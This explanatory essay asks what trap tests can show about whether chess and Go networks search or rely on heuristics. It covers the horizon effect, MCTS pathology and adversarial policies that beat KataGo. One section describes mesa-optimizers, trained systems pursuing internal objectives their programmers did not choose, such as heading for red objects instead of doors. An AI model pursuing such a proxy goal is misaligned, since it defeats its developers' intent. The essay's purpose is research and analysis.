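# What trap tests can and cannot show about learned search in neural networks

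## What is a trap test, and what is it meant to reveal?

A trap test is meant to reveal whether a trained neural network works out the consequences of its moves or applies rules it picked up in training. The tester gives the network a problem in which the most attractive move is a mistake that a player can detect only by working out what happens next, then records which move the network makes. Board games suit the method well because their rules are exact and strong programs can establish which move is right.

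Playing strength alone does not show whether a network has learned to search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, would score each legal move in a position. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. The code around the network runs no search. It has the network score every legal move, then plays the move with the highest score. Memory can't explain the puzzle results either, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The network might still run through continuations internally, or it might draw on a very large stock of learned regularities about the current position, or do some of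 both.

Very different methods can produce the same chess moves. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes two machines that would play perfectly. One calculates every continuation to the end of the game and works backwards from the results. The other looks up the correct move in a "dictionary" with an entry for each of roughly 10^43 possible positions. Nobody could build either machine, but if someone filled the dictionary with the results of the calculation, no test of the machines' moves could tell them apart. A trap test has to rely on real networks being far smaller than the dictionary and having to get their answers with fewer resources.

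### Heuristics, look-ahead and search

A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the present state to a choice or a score without working out consequences. Chess heuristics include putting rooks on open files, avoiding doubled pawns and not leaving the king exposed. Heuristics can be effective on their own. Shannon mentions a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play a king and rook against a lone king, which always forced checkmate. The problem was fairly simple because explicit rules are enough to win that ending.

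Some heuristics produce a number. Shannon's example for chess gives each type of piece a value: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn. The score f(P) of a position P is, in the main, White's total minus Black's:

f(P) = Σ v(n − n′) + further terms

The sum is over the types of piece, where v is the value of a type, n is the number White has and n′ is the number Black has. The king counts 200 points, so losing it outweighs everything else. The remaining terms cover weak pawns and mobility. Shannon called some of the coefficients rough estimates and offered the formula only as an illustration. Such a function is called an *evaluator* when a program uses it to score the positions where its look-ahead stops.

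*Look-ahead* means using a representation of future moves to choose the present one. *Search* also requires the system to generate several candidate lines of action, evaluate where they lead, and choose by comparing them. Chess programmers measure the depth of a line in plies, or moves by one side. (Papers on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built around a neural network, call a ply a "move".) Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, so two plies give about a thousand possibilities, and a whole game gives about 10^120. A practical search therefore has to stop at some depth, called its *horizon*, and rely on its evaluation of the positions there.

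Evidence that a network looks ahead is not enough to show that it searches, which also requires comparing lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network, which turns a position into move probabilities, with the engine's external search switched off. They found internal representations of future moves along the best line of play and showed that the output depended on them. They did not test whether the network compares that line with others, so they called their finding look-ahead rather than search. In a 2024 post about the paper, Jenner points out that a network could follow one promising line, find that it ends badly, and then fall back on a safe-looking move without examining it. This would be look-ahead, but arguably not search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of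 chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reported evidence that the same kind of network considers several sequences and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies strongly with the position.

At the other end, there is no sharp line between look-ahead and heuristics. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) planned experiments on small networks that find paths through mazes. They defined heuristics as learned shortcuts, such as remembered solutions to patterns that recur across mazes, and search as explicit consideration of future steps, which is closer to look-ahead as described above. Some of their hypotheses fell between the two, and they expected that a network that learned to search would use heuristics to help it. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a grandmaster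 with one second to move. Years of careful calculation have shaped the grandmaster's habits, and the move may well be the one that calculation would have given, yet little or no calculation takes place in that second. So it may not be possible to say clearly whether a whole network searches or uses heuristics, even when it is possible for a particular decision.

### A queen takes a knight

Suppose White has two tempting moves. With move A, the queen captures a knight that a black pawn defends. With move B, White wins a pawn, and Black cannot win anything back.

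By Shannon's piece values, White is 3 points better off immediately after A and 1 point better off after B. A greedy player scores the position after each of its own possible moves and looks no further, so it plays A. In Shannon's notation, it chooses the move M that makes f(MP) largest, where MP is the position after playing M in position P.

Black then takes the queen. White has gained 3 and lost 9, and stands at −6. A two-ply search includes this reply. For each white move it finds the black answer that leaves White worst off, and it then picks the white move for which that worst result is best:

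max over i of [ min over j of f(M_ij M_i P) ]

where M_i is a move by White and M_ij is Black's jth reply to it. For A the minimum is −6, and for B it is +1. The search plays B.

The greedy player's evaluator counts correctly, because White is briefly a knight ahead. But Shannon warned that an evaluator of this type applies only to relatively quiet positions, and that a count taken in the middle of an exchange, as the greedy player's is, means nothing.

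Move A makes this position a *trap*: a problem whose most attractive immediate choice leads to a worse result than a less attractive one. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, gave a stricter definition for two-player games. They say a player is at risk if some available move would give the opponent a forced win, and they call the position after that move a search trap. The trap's level is the depth of the opponent's winning strategy, and an exhaustive search one ply deeper than that can detect it. They considered only wins that an opponent could find with a reasonable amount of computation, because otherwise every losing move in chess would count as a trap. They used the term "soft traps" for milder cases, in which the bad move loses, say, a good deal of material but doesn't lose the game by force. The queen's capture of the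 knight is a soft trap. They found strict traps of level 5 or less in roughly 12% of the positions they took from 47 plies into grandmaster games.

### The two inferences and what they assume

Inferring how a network chooses its moves from the move it plays requires premises that testers usually leave unstated. In the queen-and-knight position, a tester will be tempted to conclude that an unfamiliar network does not look ahead if it falls into the trap by playing A, and that it does if it avoids the trap by playing B.

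A network that fails the test by choosing A is taken to lack look-ahead, because a system that looked ahead would have found the recapture and avoided A. This inference holds only if three things are true of the look-ahead that the network supposedly lacks.

1. *It would go deep enough, along the right line.* In the example two plies suffice. Change the position so that nothing defends the knight, but a quiet black move afterwards leaves the queen with no escape. White now loses the queen on the fourth ply, and a two-ply search still counts A as +3. A system that follows only one line also has to follow the line with the damaging reply in it.
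2. *Its evaluator would be sound.* Suppose the evaluator awards 8 points for an exposed enemy king, and that Black's recapture with the pawn opens up the king's position. A now scores −6 + 8 = +2 against +1 for B. The two-ply search works out the recapture correctly and plays A all the same.
3. *The network would act on the result.* This sounds too obvious to mention, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many puzzles in which the right move leads at an intermediate layer of Leela's network and a different move comes out at the end.

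Programs known to run a search also fall into traps, so none of these premises can be assumed. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues excluded every puzzle that Leela's network failed. They reasoned that a network that gets a puzzle wrong may still have been looking ahead along some other line, and that this would be hard to show without knowing which line.

In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe made a similar argument from failure about the Maelzel Automaton, a supposed chess-playing machine. By Shannon's account, Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally. Because the Automaton sometimes lost, he concluded that a human was operating it. A human was indeed hidden inside, but as Shannon pointed out, that conclusion does not follow from the losses. Poe should have compared the Automaton with machines that someone might actually build,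 not with an ideal one. A tester who concludes that a network does not look ahead because it fell into a trap makes the same mistake if they are comparing it with a flawless search.

Success rests on a different premise: *no heuristic could have given the same answer.* For the queen and the knight this is plainly false. "Do not capture a defended piece with a more valuable one" picks B, and a network can apply that rule to the board as it stands without representing Black's reply as a future event. Four different players would handle the position as follows:

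| Player | What it works out | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Material after each of its own moves | A |
| Rule-follower | Nothing beyond the present board; avoids capturing defended pieces with more valuable ones | B |
| Single-line look-ahead | A and the recapture; then falls back on a safe move | B |
| Two-ply search | Both moves and Black's replies to each | B |

This position identifies only the greedy player. The other three all play B, so a tester who had only this position could not tell them apart. A coin toss would also produce B half the time, so a single success would be weak evidence of search even if no clever rule could produce B.

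Testers can try to make the premise more plausible by choosing harder positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because shallow pattern-matching was probably enough for them. They also required that the full network solve each puzzle, which left about 22,500. This filter makes it less likely that heuristics can solve the remaining puzzles, but it cannot rule that out. A commenter on Jenner's post argued that a network may learn to recognise whole multi-move tactics, and the many conditions under which each works or fails, without learning any general procedure for playing moves forward. Jenner answered that recognition and look-ahead lie on a spectrum, from a fact about particular squares to a mechanism that works across a broad range of positions, and guessed that Leela is somewhere in the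 middle. The commenter's objection is still fair when testers can see only the network's moves. Where the premise does hold, the choice of B supports look-ahead, but it does not show that the network compared several lines, which is the evidence needed to establish search.

People also tend to extend both inferences from one position to the whole network. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead for certain positions, and note that human players, too, judge many positions without calculating. A network may play A here even though it calculates in other positions, or play B here without calculating.

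### Why the mechanism matters

AI safety researchers care whether a network searches or uses heuristics, not just how well it plays, because a search inside the network may be guided by an objective that its programmers did not choose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out this concern and introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained system that itself searches for outputs scoring well on an objective represented inside it. Programmers choose the objective that training rewards, but training only favours an internal objective that gives good results on the training examples, and more than one objective may do that.

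Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. An agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives lead to different places. An agent whose internal objective is to reach something red may reliably find its way to the red objects rather than the doors, because its navigation skill has carried over to the new maze but the intended goal has not. A network that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own may thus pursue that objective competently in situations absent from training, where a set of fixed habits might merely stop working.

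A trap test is appealing because it requires only a record of a network's moves to look for evidence of internal search. But Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs internally, not by its input-output behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but does no search; a human designer searched for the design. A network that avoids traps could likewise make good moves because of the search that training carried out over its parameters. Even a network that does search would meet only part of the definition, which also requires it to represent an objective internally.

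## Why do programs that certainly search still fall into traps?

One way to judge what failure on a trap shows is to give the same trap to a *known searcher*, a program whose code explicitly runs a search. Known searchers fall into traps too, even though they certainly look ahead, so we need to explain how a program can look ahead and still choose the wrong move.

Programs that search fall into traps for three common reasons. The refutation, the line of play that shows the tempting move is a mistake, may lie beyond the search horizon. The evaluator may misjudge the position the search reaches. Or the search may explore the wrong branches and miss a refutation well within the horizon. A learned search could have any of these faults. A network may also compute the right move internally but output a different one, whereas a conventional program plays whichever move its search scores highest.

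### Two faults that produce the same move

The two altered versions of the queen-and-knight position show the first two failures. In one, Black answers White's capture with the queen (move A) with a quiet move and takes the queen only on the fourth ply. In the other, Black retakes at once, but the evaluator scores White's lost position at +2 because Black's king is exposed. A two-ply search plays A in both versions instead of safely winning a pawn (move B). The table also shows what a four-ply search would do, assuming B stays at +1 and Black's king stays exposed.

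| Version of the position | Two-ply score for A | Two-ply choice | Four-ply score for A | Four-ply choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −6 | B | −6 | B |
| Black wins the queen on the fourth ply | +3 | A | −6 | B |
| Evaluator scores the lost position +2 | +2 | A | +2 | A |

A tester who records only moves sees the same blunder in both altered versions. Yet both versions meet the definition of search, because each generated White's moves, worked out Black's replies and compared the results to choose a move. Searching two plies deeper fixes one failure but not the other, so varying the amount of computation can be more informative than a single result.

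### Losses pushed over the horizon

A fixed horizon can do more harm than just hiding a threat. Berliner's *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) described the *horizon effect*, in which the interaction between the evaluator and the rule for ending the search causes unpredictable errors. The computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming Wiki, explained its best-known form. If a loss of material is inevitable, a program may insert delaying moves that push the loss past its maximum search depth, where it no longer counts. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* gives a classic example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Any human player can see at once that Black's pawns are bound to win a white bishop, but the early program in the example looks only about three plies ahead.

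Delaying a loss can make it larger, as in this invented example. Black is about to take a bishop that White cannot save, and White's program searches three plies. After any ordinary move, Black takes the bishop on the second ply and White is 3 points down. But White can also push a pawn to attack Black's queen. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, White moves again, and the search ends with White only 1 point down. So the program pushes the pawn. Black takes it, then takes the bishop, and White has lost 4 points instead of 3.

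A greedy player would have had no reason to give up the pawn. The program gave it up because it looked ahead, so a tester who took the pointless sacrifice as a sign of no look-ahead would reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

Such positions are common in real games. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) describes one in which Black is in check and a two-ply search moves the king into the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can stall for two moves with bishop checks and then free the rook, but White brings up its own rook, and Black has to give up at least queen and rook for White's queen. An eight-ply search avoids this by moving a pawn instead of the king at the start. Of the 50 complete grandmaster games analysed in the paper, 26 contained at least one soft trap, a position where the eight-ply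 and two-ply searches disagreed significantly about the value of the best move.

### Effort spent on the wrong branches

The programs so far examine every move to a fixed depth. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead grows its tree unevenly, spending most effort on the moves that look most promising. In its standard form, UCT, each iteration starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position s it picks the move a with the highest value of

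Q(s,a) + c √( log n(s) / n(s,a) )

where Q(s,a) is the average result so far of playing a, n(s) is the number of visits to the position, and n(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The second term favours moves that the search has tried less often, and the constant c sets how much that counts. (At the opponent's turns the search picks the move that is worst for the player in the same way.) When the walk reaches a new position, UCT estimates its value, either with an evaluator or by playing random moves to the end of the game, and averages the estimate into every position on the path.

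Averaging can hide a refutation. Suppose Black has 30 replies to the queen's capture, of which 29 leave White 3 points up and one, the recapture, leaves White 6 points down. If the search has tried each reply once, the average is (29 × 3 − 6) / 30 = +2.7, and A still looks much better than B at +1. A falls below B only when the recapture receives more than two-ninths of the visits. UCT will reach that share fairly soon, since the recapture is plainly Black's best reply. A refutation that needs several precise moves in a row takes much longer to find. Using artificial game trees, Ramanujan and colleagues showed that the time UCT needs grows exponentially with the depth of the critical choices.

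The strict traps that Ramanujan and colleagues defined in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* make it possible to isolate this fault. In a trap of level k, the opponent has a k-move winning strategy:

∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … ∃a_k such that the opponent has won

Here the a's are the opponent's moves and the b's are the player's replies. The opponent has a first move such that, whatever the player replies, the opponent has a second move, and so on until the opponent wins. The paper's use of odd levels and its figure for the required depth make sense only if k counts plies by both sides, although the definition, read literally, counts only the opponent's moves. A level-3 trap is then a move by the opponent, any reply by the player, and a winning move by the opponent.

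An exhaustive minimax search, which assumes the best play by both sides, needs a depth of k + 1 to find such a trap, because the mistake takes one ply and the punishment takes k. The winning strategy ends in an actual win, so the search can recognise it without relying on its evaluator. If a search has the resources to search exhaustively to this depth and still misses the trap, neither a short horizon nor a poor evaluator adequately explains the failure.

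Shallow traps were a little more common in games that a program played partly at random than in the grandmaster games. As many as 15% of positions at the 47th ply had one in the partly random games, compared with roughly 12% in the grandmaster games. The researchers thought such traps were very unlikely or even impossible in Go, where players win by accumulating territory across the whole board rather than by capturing one piece. They suggested that this helps explain why UCT did well at Go and poorly at chess.

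They then let UCT search about as many nodes (positions in its tree) as minimax needed to find the trap. Scores ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the trap move should have scored close to −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's best move | Best move by seven-ply minimax | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
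| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

*UCT's scores for three moves on each of four chess boards*

At level 5, UCT scored a forced loss at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, a difference of one hundredth on a scale two units wide. UCT did not prefer the trap move on any of the four boards, so it would have passed all four in a test that recorded only moves. Yet at level 5 it was far from establishing that the trap move loses. Each row of the table comes from a single board, so the table can't show how often UCT goes wrong. Ramanujan and colleagues argued that margins this thin would lead UCT into soft traps over a full game, which is plausible but goes beyond what the table shows.

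Perhaps UCT had not visited the trap often enough. In a test of this explanation, UCT started from the trap position itself and could search up to ten times as many nodes as minimax needed. At level 3 the score fell quickly to −1. At levels 5 and 7 it generally stayed above −0.15, though in some runs UCT found the level-7 win after about five times minimax's effort. UCT searched deep enough to find the wins, but it spent much of its time on positions beyond them. It spent nearly 70% of its time deeper than the fifth level in the level-5 trap, and nearly 95% deeper than the seventh in the level-7 trap, going down as far as the twentieth.

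A better evaluator did not remove UCT's handicap. In the companion study, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced UCT's random playouts with the evaluator of GNU Chess, a free chess program. With 1,000 iterations, the new version scored 96.5% against the old one with 10,000. But even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same evaluator. Since both programs shared an evaluator, the handicap must come from which positions UCT searches and how it combines their scores.

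### When looking further makes the choice worse

Searching more does not always keep a program out of a trap. Deeper search was a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but it can also lead to worse decisions. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, recount how Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in the early 1980s in which deeper minimax searches made worse decisions, an effect called *look-ahead pathology*.

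A simple calculation shows how a faulty evaluator can make a searching program fall into a trap. White has one winning move and one losing move. The evaluator labels positions "won" or "lost" for White and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. If White labels the position after each move, plays the move labeled "won", and tosses a coin when the labels agree, it chooses the winning move 90% of the time.

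Suppose the player now searches one ply further, and Black has 30 replies to each move. After the winning move, all 30 positions are won for White. The search judges a move by the worst position for White that can follow it, so a single wrong label makes the winning move look lost. The chance that all 30 labels are right is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. After the losing move, suppose that one reply refutes it and the other 29 do not. That move also looks lost almost every time. The two moves therefore get the same label about 95% of the time, and the player chooses between them by coin flip. Overall, it picks the winning move in only about 52% of cases, so the extra ply has removed nearly all the benefit of the evaluator.

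According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that minimax pathology is most pronounced when there are many moves per position, the true values of neighbouring positions are only weakly related, and the evaluator has few distinct values. The calculation above was set up to meet all three conditions. Real games are usually less extreme. Nau and colleagues found pathology in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but did not find it to be widespread.

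Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether UCT could also go wrong in this way. They generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. When the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, which they call the *critical rate*. Every move keeps the win when γ is 0, and only one does when γ is 1. They ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations.

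At γ = 1, more iterations led to worse choices regardless of the evaluator, the exploration constant c or the number of moves per position. At γ = 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a high c, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax showed the same effect, particularly from γ = 0.7 upwards. This happened with an evaluator that had many distinct values, contrary to what the 2010 account would suggest.

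They also proved that UCT can behave like this with a *perfect* evaluator. If c is large enough, UCT spreads its visits evenly, and the score of a move becomes an average over all the positions below it. For games with b moves per position, let

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b)

Their equations imply that the expected share of won positions below the right move differs from the share below a losing move by kⁿ after n further plies. With γ = 1 and b = 2, k is one half, so after ten plies the averages below the two moves differ by less than one in a thousand, even though every individual evaluation is correct.

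The theorem requires an extreme setting, c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a search of N nodes. For N = 100 that is about 330, whereas the 2010 chess experiments used 0.4. In practice the pathology often appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated, using the Stockfish engine, that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. They did not show that UCT plays real chess worse when it has more time, and they left open whether the pathology occurs outside artificial games. Where it does occur, a searcher could pass a trap test with a small budget and fail the same test with a larger one.

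### The attacks on KataGo

These failures also occur in strong programs playing real games, such as KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. KataGo runs MCTS guided by a neural network that suggests moves (its policy output) and estimates the chance of winning (its value output). The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of passes down the tree for each move.

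Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by setting up a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a large ring, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo lost 95.7% of 1,052 games even with 4,096 visits per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans. In sets of 50 games at far higher settings, the adversary won 82% at a million visits per move and 72% at ten million, where one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

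The error is clearly in the evaluator. In the games KataGo lost, its value network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed that estimate only one move before the capture. The researchers also compared the network's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 but diverged sharply in a few channels at layer 26.

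But a bad evaluation is not enough to defeat a search, as an earlier attack by Wang and colleagues shows. That adversary got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. After KataGo's last move, its value network gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning, though it won only 1.2% of those games. This error was at least as bad as the one about rings, but a little search corrected it. The adversary's win rate fell from 100% against KataGo without search to about 15% at 8 visits, and from 32 visits the attack no longer worked. Two passes end the game, so even a tiny search reaches the real score and no longer depends on the evaluator. With the ring, nothing contradicts the mistaken estimate until the search gets much closer to the capture.

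Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that KataGo lost at low search settings with 25 that it lost at ten million visits. On average, KataGo's last chance to save the game came 6.4 moves before the capture in the low-search games and 8.4 moves before it in the high-search games. The adversary in the high-search games had trained against versions of KataGo that searched more, and had probably learned to favour traps that take more moves to complete.

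Eight moves is a short distance for a program that can make millions of visits. Yet when the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits to find a saving move in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move every time. This is probably because the three causes reinforce one another. The value network rates positions on the way to the capture as safe, so MCTS tends to explore the lines that lead there too little to find the capture.

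Humans do not need a deep search to escape the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that even an amateur can defend against the ring by capturing the small group inside it first.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the new networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved networks. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. The table gives the win rates of several attacks at two levels of search. The figures for the 2022 network come from Wang and colleagues.

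| Version of KataGo | Attack | With less search | With more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024, trained on rings | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of training | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
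| After nine rounds of training | "Atari" attack | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

A different kind of network did not solve the problem either. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer instead, and a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They also tested ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and report that it is more robust but still vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduced that network. No later test of KataGo's own defences seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the 56% applies to the network of May 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

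### Doesn't more search help?

The attacker's win rate falls in every row of the table as KataGo searches more. A defender of trap tests could argue that this supports the original inference, because if more search makes failure less likely, failure must be evidence against search.

The falling win rates might have other explanations. Wang and colleagues note that their adversary usually predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did no search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. More search might also just lead KataGo to build fewer rings, without judging them any better. To rule this out, they took ten positions from lost games, each at KataGo's last chance to win, and varied only the number of visits. KataGo chose wrongly in all ten at the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in two at 5,000, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. So search does help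 KataGo out of these traps, and the defender is right that failure can be some evidence of less search.

Falling into a trap is poor evidence that a program does not search. Every figure in the table comes from a program that was running MCTS, and with ten million visits per move it still lost most of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

How much search helps also varies widely with the trap. The success rate of the "atari" attack, named after the Go term for stones that can be captured on the next move, fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo's visits rose eightfold. The original ring attack's success rate fell only 25 percentage points when visits rose more than two thousandfold. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, suggested that the atari attack may work by delaying the collapse until it is too far off for the network to notice. The sharp drop fits that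 explanation, since extra search would reach the collapse.

Tseng and colleagues compared these improvements with how quickly a version of KataGo gains on a copy of itself when only one of the two gets more search. Against the strongest adversaries, the defended versions improved much more slowly than that. A network's strength in ordinary play is therefore a poor guide to how much search it would need to escape a particular trap. Without a rough estimate of that amount, a tester cannot tell a network that searched too little from one that did not search at all.

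## Can a system without look-ahead pass a trap test?

A system without look-ahead can pass a trap test if it has a rule that avoids the trap. In the queen-and-knight position, a system that follows the rule "do not capture a defended piece with a more valuable one" saves the queen without calculating Black's reply.

A tester can defeat this rule with the altered position, in which the knight is undefended but capturing it lets Black trap the queen with a quiet move. The rule allows the capture, and White loses the queen. But a programmer can add a second rule, such as "do not put the queen where it has only one safe way out". That rule will reject some good captures, so it will need exceptions. The tester can then look for a position that beats the longer list, but in principle the programmer can always extend the list to handle it.

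### A copy that plays the same moves

Take any program that chooses its moves by searching. For each position s and legal move a, let Q(s,a) be the value that the search returns for a. The program plays the move with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax over a of Q(s,a)

Suppose a second player has all these values in a table. It plays the legal move with the highest entry and breaks ties as the search does, so it makes the same move as the search in every position. For the queen and the knight, the two-ply search returns −6 for A and +1 for B, so the second player reads those values from its table and plays B. The table is a heuristic because it maps each position directly to a score.

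The argument also covers searches that pick moves partly at random, because the table can store the probability of each move. It also covers searches that take earlier moves into account, for example to avoid repeating a position, as long as s includes the history of the game.

A player with a table of the three-ply search's scores would also make the search's mistakes, such as pushing the pawn that only postpones the loss of the bishop. So a blunder that normally comes only from look-ahead does not prove that the player is looking ahead.

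The argument does not show that the values are easy to obtain. A player that gets Q(s,a) by running the search is itself searching. But a record of moves shows at most which move has the highest Q-value in each position, and a test covers a finite number of positions, so a mimic needs only the right moves for those positions to pass.

### How large does the table have to be?

For a fixed set of test positions, the table can be tiny. With about 30 legal moves to choose from, recording one move takes about log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. For 10,000 positions that makes

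10,000 × 4.9 ≈ 49,000 bits

or about 6 kilobytes, as much as two or three pages of plain text. This assumes that the positions always come in the same order. If they can come in any order, the program also has to recognise them, and a 64-bit fingerprint for each would add 80 kilobytes. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has more than 5,000 parameters for every bit in the 6-kilobyte list, so lack of room can't be what stops a network of that size from storing the answers.

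A good objection to the 6-kilobyte table is that it doesn't generalise. Whoever fills it must know the test positions in advance, and on any other position the program can only guess, with about one chance in 30 of being right. To meet this objection, the table would have to be big enough to cover every position the tester might choose.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind to argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one and types its next line. The machine would give sensible answers to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking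 beforehand.

In one of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He repeats the first grandmaster's move on the second board, then plays the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and so on. Without looking ahead at all, Jones would do as well on traps as a grandmaster, because the grandmasters do the calculation behind his moves.

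Block accepted that the table was absurdly large. He estimated that it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. A tester who wants to know how an actual network works can reasonably demand more than logical possibility.

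Physics puts a strict limit on the full table. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. Speech at 200 words a minute carries about 17 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times every second. If a machine of radius r stores α bits per unit of volume (with the constant for a sphere included in α) and speech carries β bits a second, the longest conversation it can cover is

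t = log₂(α r³) / β

Because time grows only with the logarithm of space, extra space adds very little time. A machine as large as the universe, with one bit in each of the smallest physically meaningful volumes, would last about 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine reduces this to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre would last less than 6 seconds.

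This rules out a table that must answer anything an interrogator might type. A trap test with a published list of positions is much easier for a table to pass, because the table has to cover only the list. Even when size does rule out a table, the tester has relied on a fact about the inside of the system, which is how much it can store. Block made a similar point against critics who wanted to add a condition about computing resources to the definition of intelligence. He thought they had already conceded that internal processing matters.

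Others have questioned whether the table would lack intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argued that automatic program transformations might turn a working model of a mind into such a table. If so, the table would be an optimised version of an intelligent program, and we should credit it with the same mental states. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal process. Neither reply helps a tester looking for search, because search is by definition something a system does when it chooses a move, and the table does not do this even if an earlier search filled it.

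Block also described a more practical mimic, which combines relatively few stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" for everything else. A chess network could likewise combine memorised patterns with general rules. Showing that the full table is impossible does not rule out this combination.

### Rules that work on new problems

Unlike table entries, rules can apply to cases nobody has seen. Some games even have a short rule that gives perfect play. Fraenkel (1996) describes one such game, Scoring, in *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess*. Two players take turns subtracting a whole number from 1 to t from a score, and whoever reaches zero wins.

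Suppose two players take turns subtracting a whole number from 1 to t from a score, and whoever reaches zero wins. If t is 3 and the score is 5, subtracting 3 gets closest to zero but leaves 2, which the opponent can subtract to win. The right move is to subtract 1 and leave 4, because whatever the opponent then subtracts, the player can subtract the rest. The position is a small trap that a short search would expose. But a player can also pass the test without considering any replies, by dividing the score by t + 1 and subtracting the remainder, which is 1 in this case.

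The same rule works for a score of 1,000,001, where the remainder is again 1. A program that looked ahead to the end of the game would have to follow lines hundreds of thousands of plies long. Testing with new, ever larger scores will never reveal that a program is using the rule instead of looking ahead.

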